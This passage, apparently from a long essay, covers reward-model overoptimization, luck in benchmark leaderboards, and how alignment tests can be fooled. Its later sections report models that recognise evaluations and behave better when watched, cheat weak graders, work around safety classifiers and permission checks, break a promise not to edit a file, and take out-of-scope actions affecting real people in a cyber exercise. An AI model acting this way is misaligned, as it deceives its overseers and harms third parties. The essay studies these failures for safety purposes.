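A reward model might behave like this if most of its training examples were sensible answers. It would score sensible answers consistently but strange ones erratically, giving some of them far too high a score. Higher scores would tend to indicate better answers in the ordinary range but worse ones at the very top, so this is an extremal effect, even though no distribution changes.

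The extremal label therefore seems right for the downturn, but the mechanism is less certain. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the answers outside the proxy's training data. This is plausible in reinforcement learning, because the language model changes. In best-of-n selection, however, every candidate comes from the same model that wrote the training examples, so high-scoring answers are rare in that data rather than outside it. The 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 answers, and only about 180 of them would be in the top 0.1%, where a best-of-1,000 winner typically falls.

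### Why penalizing KL may not help

In RLHF, developers usually keep the language model close to the base model by subtracting a penalty proportional to KL from the proxy score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping training earlier. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

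Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a base model's answer scores above t is t⁻³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A second model behaves like the base model 99% of the time and gives an answer that scores above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score is about 15 points higher than the base model's, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats, about a ninth of the divergence from taking the best of 10 answers.

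The model can achieve the same gain while staying even closer to the base model if it gives high-scoring answers more rarely but makes their scores more extreme. If it gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score still rises by 15 points, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.0003 nats. Almost all of its answers are then ones the base model would give, so average true value hardly changes unless the rare answers are extraordinarily good or bad. This strategy doesn't work when scores are normally distributed, because giving an answer 1,000 standard deviations above average 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

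The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that score and KL may well grow together instead. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. But they consider independence unlikely in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well RLHF has worked.

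Best-of-n selection is less vulnerable to this trick because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1% would take at least 10 million candidates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a related bound, showing that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's average score grows no faster than a power of ln n. This limits how inflated the score can get, but the winner may still be no better than a random answer.

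### Early stopping in reinforcement learning

The downturn also occurs in systems much simpler than language models. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids to cross. For each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. This figure counts even tiny drops and depends on the worlds they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often the downturn occurs in real AI systems.

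The paper explains this geometrically. An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which reward increases. An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises as well. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower true reward. As in the earlier example with a circular boundary, the harm comes from the limits on what is possible.

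If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, this picture gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. The agent stops when the proxy reward it gains per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the rate for moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half that rate. Below it, the agent is moving at more than 60 degrees to the proxy's direction, so some reward function within 30 degrees of the proxy would be falling.

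The rule removed every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops as soon as any possible true reward could fall, even though the actual one would usually have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer applies.

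### Where best-of-n selection turns down

Khalaf and colleagues use an example in which the turning point has an exact answer. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let its true value be proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile. The expected true value of the best of n is then proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

On a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1, this rises from 0.19 for a single answer to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13. It then falls to exactly the single-answer value at n = 156 and to 0.03 at n = 1,000.

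They also tested 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a proxy that was accurate except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed it. With the top 5% reversed, the harm was clear by about n = 50. This makes sense because the best of 50 summaries has a 92% chance of coming from the top 5%.

The results were less consistent for proxies trained on a gold model's labels. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As n increased, true value rose and then fell with some proxies, especially those trained on less data or on labels with 25% random noise. With others, it fell from the start, or fell and later recovered, so no single n marks the turning point for all proxies.

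True value can have more than one turning point as n rises, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that rules this out for any bounded true value. Suppose answers are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and again in the top 0.1%, and worthless elsewhere. The chance that the winner is good rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at about n = 45, and recovers to 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. A developer who sees a decline therefore can't assume that it will continue, or that the first peak is the highest.

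The tail of the error also matters, as the theorems on independent error predict. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated selection from up to n = 512 candidates with a bounded true value. With normal error, true value never began to fall. With heavy-tailed errors, drawn from t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it began to fall at every correlation tested, though higher correlations delayed and weakened the decline. With 30 degrees of freedom, there was no decline by n = 512, although in theory one must eventually occur. That decline is so slow that it would take about 3 × 10³² candidates to reach the stage that the heaviest-tailed case reached at n = 512.

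Huang and colleagues derive a bound that doesn't require independence. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the winner's shortfall from a policy that always gives good answers is at most

C/n + ε√n

when true value runs from 0 to 1. Here ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, measured as the square root of its mean squared error. If good answers make up a fraction p of the base model's output, C is 1/p. The first term shrinks as n rises because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because selection can make the answers with the worst errors up to n times as likely.

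If one answer in ten is good and the typical error is 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the second term is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues prove that this worst case can occur. In their tests, selecting with the weak OASST model first raised accuracy on school mathematics and then lowered it, while some of the stronger reward models were still improving accuracy at n = 8,192.

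### Remedies

Two of the tested remedies make selection less greedy. Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the candidate's score and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. With a well-chosen λ, true value reached about the same peak as ordinary best-of-n did at its best n, then stayed almost level as n increased. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0.

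Huang and colleagues' method, inference-time pessimism, sets a cutoff and picks among the answers above it, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is 0.9, no answer becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was before selection, however many candidates the developer generates. Quantilization has a similar limit.

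With the OASST reward model, pessimism turned Mistral's 12.1% loss on school mathematics into a 4.2% gain, and its 20.1% loss on harder mathematics into a 10.3% gain. With the much better ArmoRM, it reduced the gain on school mathematics from 63.7% to 53.2%. Pessimism therefore helps when the reward model is bad and hurts when it is good. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, ordinary best-of-n did about as well on these tests, so most of the benefit came from selecting less strongly rather than from the exact method.

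Choosing n, λ or a cutoff well requires some information about true value. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it from a one-time calibration, in which a developer scores a sample of answers with both the proxy and a slower, more trustworthy judge. That sample is enough to estimate the whole curve up to n equal to the sample size, so the developer doesn't need a new experiment for each n.

Some newer methods try to avoid the need for trusted labels. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes using only reward scores to estimate the risk of oversampling, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures the tail of the scores for each prompt to decide how cautious selection should be. Both depend on assumptions that can't be checked from the scores alone. The first method is designed for cases where the scores of correct and wrong answers form separate groups,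 and it may fail if wrong answers score higher on average. For the second, a long tail of high scores could come from a few excellent answers or from a few large scoring errors.

Developers can also improve the proxy as they go by collecting labels on the answers that selection produces and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up. With k rounds of equal length, the true value at the distance where it originally peaked would be 1 + ln k times as high, or about 2.4 times with four rounds. All of the gain comes from the β term, and the regressional gap remains. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail once the rounds are too short.

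## How much luck is in a top benchmark score

Reward models score single answers. Developers and buyers choose between whole AI models mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a change to the code. It solves the problem if the project's tests then pass, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

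That score is the model's average on a sample of 500 problems. A buyer wants to know the true value V, the share of all problems of this kind that the model would solve. If V is 79%, the standard error of the score is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the model could easily score 77% or 81%. Running it again on the same 500 problems wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from the choice of problems.

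This noise biases the top score among many models upward, which is the optimizer's curse described earlier. If 13 models all had a true value of 79% and their errors were independent, the highest score among them would average about 82%.

### Why shared tasks reduce the bias

The errors aren't independent, because every model attempts the same problems. If the 500 happen to include unusually many easy ones, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same.

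Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, works out the effect for normally distributed errors. Suppose each candidate's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ. We can then split each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of the candidate's own, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Picking the top scorer can't exploit the shared part. Among equally good candidates, the winner's score is therefore too high by

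σ · √(1 − ρ) · (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

Suppose two models each solve 79% of the problems, and each solves 7% that the other fails. They agree on the remaining 86%, so the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.58 and the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.65. If every pair among the 13 models were like this, the winner would be overrated by 2.0 points instead of 3.0.

### Estimating the bias from the leaderboard itself

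Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias for real leaderboards (SOTA means "state of the art"). Their SWE-bench Verified data, from February 2026, form a table with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of 173 entries. An entry is a language model together with the software that lets it read and edit code. The method is a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the data already in hand:

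1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep all 173 results for each task drawn.
2. Rank the entries on those tasks, and record how much better the winner does on them than on the full 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than one of 500.
5. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

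The procedure treats the full table as the truth, so the excess in step 2 is known exactly. Each draw takes a whole row, which preserves any luck the entries share, so there is no need to estimate ρ.

The samples contain fewer than 500 tasks because the gaps between entries in the full table are partly luck. Samples of 500 would reshuffle the top entries too little, as if more of those gaps were real. In smaller samples, noise hides the small gaps but not the large ones. The sample size, 268, is 500 to the power 0.9, a rule of thumb that Xu and colleagues fixed before looking at the results. Lower powers, down to 0.4, gave larger adjustments on every benchmark they examined, up to 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified.

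The method subtracts 1.12 points for first place on SWE-bench Verified. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, so Xu and colleagues subtract the average of the first- and second-place adjustments, 0.90 points, to get an adjusted score of 78.3%.

The same samples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them (with ties split among the tied entries), and the third-placed entry, which had scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of ranks that covers its rank in at least 80% of the samples, and group entries into a tier when all their ranges share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 entries. It grows to 29 with 99% ranges and shrinks to 4 if results on tasks from the same software project vary together, though the score adjustment hardly changes in that case.

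The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. Xu and colleagues advise developers who claim a record to lead by more than the estimated inflation. This is only a rough test, because the previous record was inflated too and part of the inflation cancels out. But there is a more direct reason for caution. An increase of 0.8 points means solving four more problems. For two models like those in the example above, results differ on 70 problems, and luck alone would typically shift the difference between their totals by √70, or about eight.

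### Other benchmarks, and a check

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. First-place adjustments ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, more than one model shared the top tier. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
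| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

The number of tasks matters more here than the number of competitors. The airline test has only seven entries, but its leader's score drops by three points because the test has only 50 tasks. The telecom test is also small, but its leader is well ahead, so luck had little to do with who won.

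To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, adjusted the winner's score, and compared it with the same model's score on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the size of the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18, but on the LiveBench instruction test it was still 3.22, down from 7.83. The unadjusted errors are larger than the adjustments in the table partly because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

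The adjustment increased the error on two benchmarks, the telecom test and a pooled version of LiveBench. Both had a clear leader, and the method tends to subtract too much in that case. In a simulated contest between models with true values of 50% and 60%, it subtracted 0.18 points when the real bias was less than 0.01.

Xu and colleagues also generated 100 artificial leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true values. The winner was overrated by 1.41 points on average before the adjustment and by 0.21 after it. Shrinkage towards the average of all the entries still left the winner overrated by 1.10 points, probably because the 173 entries vary so widely that shrinkage removes very little of a leader's advantage. The adjustment reduced the typical error in the winner's score much less than the bias, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because it can only correct for the average amount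 of luck and some winners are luckier than others.

### What the luck costs a buyer

In another of the paper's simulations, two models have true values of 50% and 50.5% and independent results on 500 tasks. The winner's score exceeds its true value by 1.25 points on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. But the worse model is only half a point worse, so the average loss from trusting the ranking is about 0.2 points. The leader is still more likely to be the better model, but a lead that is mostly noise doesn't justify paying much more for it or going to the trouble of switching from the other model.

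Benchmark designers can reduce the bias by adding tasks. If the leading models are about equally good, the winner's expected inflation is δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on the models and the kind of task. Keeping it below ε therefore takes about

N ≥ (δ/ε)²

For SWE-bench Verified, δ is √500 × 1.12, or about 25. Limiting the inflation to 1 point would take about 630 tasks. Limiting it to half a point would take about 2,500, and limiting it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000. The last figure is probably too high, because a benchmark that large would start to show differences between models that look equal on 500 tasks.

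### Selection before anyone sees the scores

The bootstrap corrects only for selection among the entries in the table, but developers also select before they publish. A company finishing a new model usually has several candidates, such as training runs with different random seeds, checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and versions with different final training. If it publishes only the best score, the others never appear in the table. Xu and colleagues list such selective reporting among the biases their method doesn't cover.

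Biau's formula gives a rough estimate of how much luck inflates the top score. With 27 equally good candidates, a standard error of 1.8 points and independent errors, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high. Checkpoints from a single training run tend to solve and fail the same problems, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess would be only about 1.2 points. Trying many near-copies of a model therefore inflates the top score less than trying the same number of very different models.

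Heavy selection can also make an inflated result look reliable. In one of Biau's examples, each study compares 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0 and reports the highest. A single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10, while the reported maximum averages 0.35 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Two such studies would agree closely and both be wrong. Similar scores from two developers who each picked their best run are therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

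The best-documented case of private selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the rating of the one they chose. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

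To show the role of luck, the paper's researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The paper also simulated the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

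LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. They put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. They also pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two noisy ratings will publish the higher one.

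A rough calculation supports the operators' view of the size of the effect. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena rating after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6 at 3,000. The highest-rated of 50 identical copies would then be overrated by about 14 points at 3,000 votes, and the highest-rated of 27 by about 22 points at 1,000 votes. A gain of 100 points would require variants that voters like to different degrees, and most of that gain would be a real improvement by the voters' standards. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but a company allowed to enter 27 variants still has an advantage over one that enters a single model.

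LMArena also argues that the bias quickly disappears as new users vote. Votes cast after the variant is chosen are free of it, but if the earlier votes still count towards the rating, they only dilute the bias. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave 60% of it. Under Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated in April 2026), a privately tested model's rating is marked as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after its release. Any developer can still test several variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published.

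### When the benchmark itself wears out

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, neither of which is sampling luck.

The first is that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

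The second reason is contamination, meaning that some of the problems or solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection of which software version had introduced that parameter. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

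The flawed problems alone change what a high score means. They number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the test itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge or a lucky guess, a model with neither could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. A rise from 40% to 60% would mostly reflect better programming, but any rise above 84% would have to come from memory or guessing. This is an extremal effect because higher scores would stop reflecting better programming at the top of the range.

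Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces sampling luck but doesn't fix these flaws. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks, also taken from the history of real software projects. At a score of 80%, the larger number of tasks lowers the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.5. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient. Without those, its two reviews give 23% and 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

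The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and guesses or memory may explain others. Models can also cheat by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models did this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

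The split-half check can't detect any of this, because both halves contain the same mixture of flawed and familiar tasks. To find these problems, a developer would need new tasks, written after the model's training and checked by people who know the subject. OpenAI now recommends privately written tasks but calls this approach resource-intensive, which tends to keep such benchmarks small. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and the same δ as SWE-bench Verified, luck alone would inflate the winner's score by about 2.5 points.

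## Choosing the model that looks most aligned

A buyer can use benchmark scores to judge whether a model can do a job. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what its developer and users intend even when nobody is checking. Alignment tests put a model in situations that encourage misbehavior. For example, a tester might forbid the model to edit a file and then assign it a task that requires editing that file.

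Let the true value V be the share of situations in real use, including those nobody checks, in which the model behaves well, and let the score U be the share of alignment tests it passes. Suppose a model passes all 100 of its tests but would pass only 99% of an unlimited supply of similar ones. If it did not recognize those situations as tests, it would behave well in 96% of them, and in real use it behaves well in 93% of situations. The score is then seven points too high. One point comes from sampling noise, three from test recognition, and three from gaps in what the tests cover. Running more tests of the same kind reduces only the sampling noise.

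Gaps in coverage are hard to avoid because some misbehaviour is very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, 300 tests that resembled ordinary use would have a 97% chance of missing the problem, and testers would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers therefore write unusually tempting situations, and the result depends on whether they thought of the right temptations.

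### When a perfect record is a bad sign

Test recognition can do more damage than the other two errors because it can make the worst candidates look best. Suppose 90% of candidate models are sound and fail 2% of tests through ordinary mistakes. Another 9% are flawed and fail 10%. Both kinds behave the same in real use as in tests. The remaining 1% recognize and pass every test, but misbehave in 30% of comparable situations in real use. The developer keeps only models that pass every test.

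| Tests | Models with a perfect record | Sound | Flawed | Recognize tests | Average failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 78% | 95% | 4% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 50% | 97% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 13% | 92% | under 0.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 17% | under 0.1% | 83% | 25% |

The first few dozen tests help because they remove flawed models much faster than sound ones. After that, hardly any flawed models are left, but each further test eliminates 2% of the remaining sound models and none of the models that recognize tests. The odds that a surviving model is a test-recognizer rather than a sound one double every 34 tests. The share of survivors that are sound peaks at about 34 tests, and from about 114 tests onwards, a survivor is less likely to be sound than a model picked at random before any testing.

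Error that was independent of true value could never make selection worse than chance, but here the models that behave worst in use have the largest error in their favour. The effect is also extremal, because a higher score makes a model more likely to be sound except at the very top. After 300 tests, a model with six failures is almost certainly sound, but one with no failures probably isn't. If a model hid its behaviour deliberately, the effect would also be adversarial, but the calculation would be the same.

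The reversal happens only because sound models sometimes fail tests. If they never failed, the sound share would climb to 98.9% and stay there however many tests the developer ran. If they failed 0.1% of tests, the share would still be 98.5% after 300 tests. Finding and fixing tests that mark good behaviour as bad, the way some SWE-bench tests rejected correct code, is therefore worthwhile.

A developer who can't repair the tests can accept models that fail a few of them. Among models with at most two failures in 300 tests, 84% are sound. With a limit of 12 failures, 98.9% of the accepted models are sound, and about 99% of all sound models are accepted, compared with 0.2% under the perfect-record rule. The higher limit stops the developer from rejecting sound models, but it doesn't remove the models that recognize tests.

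Rejecting every model with a perfect record would work in the example, but in practice it could miss models that recognize tests. Real models of this kind also make ordinary mistakes, and a capable one could fail a few tests on purpose.

To remove these models, the developer needs tests that no model can distinguish from real use. Suppose the developer adds ten such tests and again requires a perfect record. Among models that passed all 300 ordinary tests, the sound share rises from 17% to 86%. If the test-recognizers can identify half of the new tests, the share rises only to 47%. Ten disguised tests therefore help more here than hundreds of additional ordinary ones, provided that the disguise works.

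### How well models recognize tests

These proportions are assumptions, and nobody knows what share of real candidates would behave this way. Whether models can tell a test from real use is easier to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarizes an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

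If the ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model whose cutoff catches half of all tests would wrongly suspect about 9% of real transcripts if its score is 0.83, and about 1% if its score is 0.95. Recognition at these levels is good but well short of the perfect recognition in the example. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, also reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

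A model that can classify transcripts as tests or real use when asked may not consider during a task whether it is being tested, and a model that does consider this may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measured.

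Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a version of it before release and published the findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

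Anthropic's own figure of 43% is a different measure. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which meant that the model under study treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this is the highest share among Anthropic's recent models, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

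Neither number measures how the model behaves in use. A model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of tests might consider it just as often with ordinary users, and then its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish tests from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two, using another AI model to count how often the Beam model says that it is being tested. Beam said so about as often in the safety evaluations as on real users' prompts, except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

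The 43% figure is closer to a measure of behaviour, because it counts only cases where awareness affected a choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have granted, or it might act recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the assessment. The rating may well be right, but the high awareness figures make the model's good test results weaker support for it. In an earlier case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

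### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments have changed what a model believes about the test and then observed its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (optional notes about data types) to its code only during evaluations. The model sometimes added them without mentioning a test, so a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be behaving differently than it would in use. The paper also cites evidence that models often behave more safely when they say they suspect a test, which would inflate their scores.

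The clearest recent example involves Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

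On peralice's whole set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%, so anyone choosing by that test would pick Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and tried the added sentence on one task, so peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, most of the gap between the two models' test scores would be error rather than a difference in true value.

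Evaluations can also make a model look less aligned than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six models studied did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. For instance, a model that mistakes a warning for a puzzle might try to get past it.

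Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their results. Telling them the correct objective improved their results substantially, and telling them a wrong one made their results worse. This may explain why peralice's sentence had such a strong effect, since it revealed both that there was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour.

A study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs about what earns a high score. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the design. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finished tasks, and the other learned the opposite. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task. With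 a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy that expected a reward for finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that expected a reward for honesty. A model like this can look honest on any test that rewards honesty, so passing such a test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it expects a reward for something else.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often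 reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model's failure rate can fall either through better training or because the model recognises that it is being tested. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1, and cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI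 disagree about which explanation accounts for the better behaviour of newer models. To find out, evaluators would have to vary the cues that reveal a test, or compare the results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

### Choosing a finished model or training on the test

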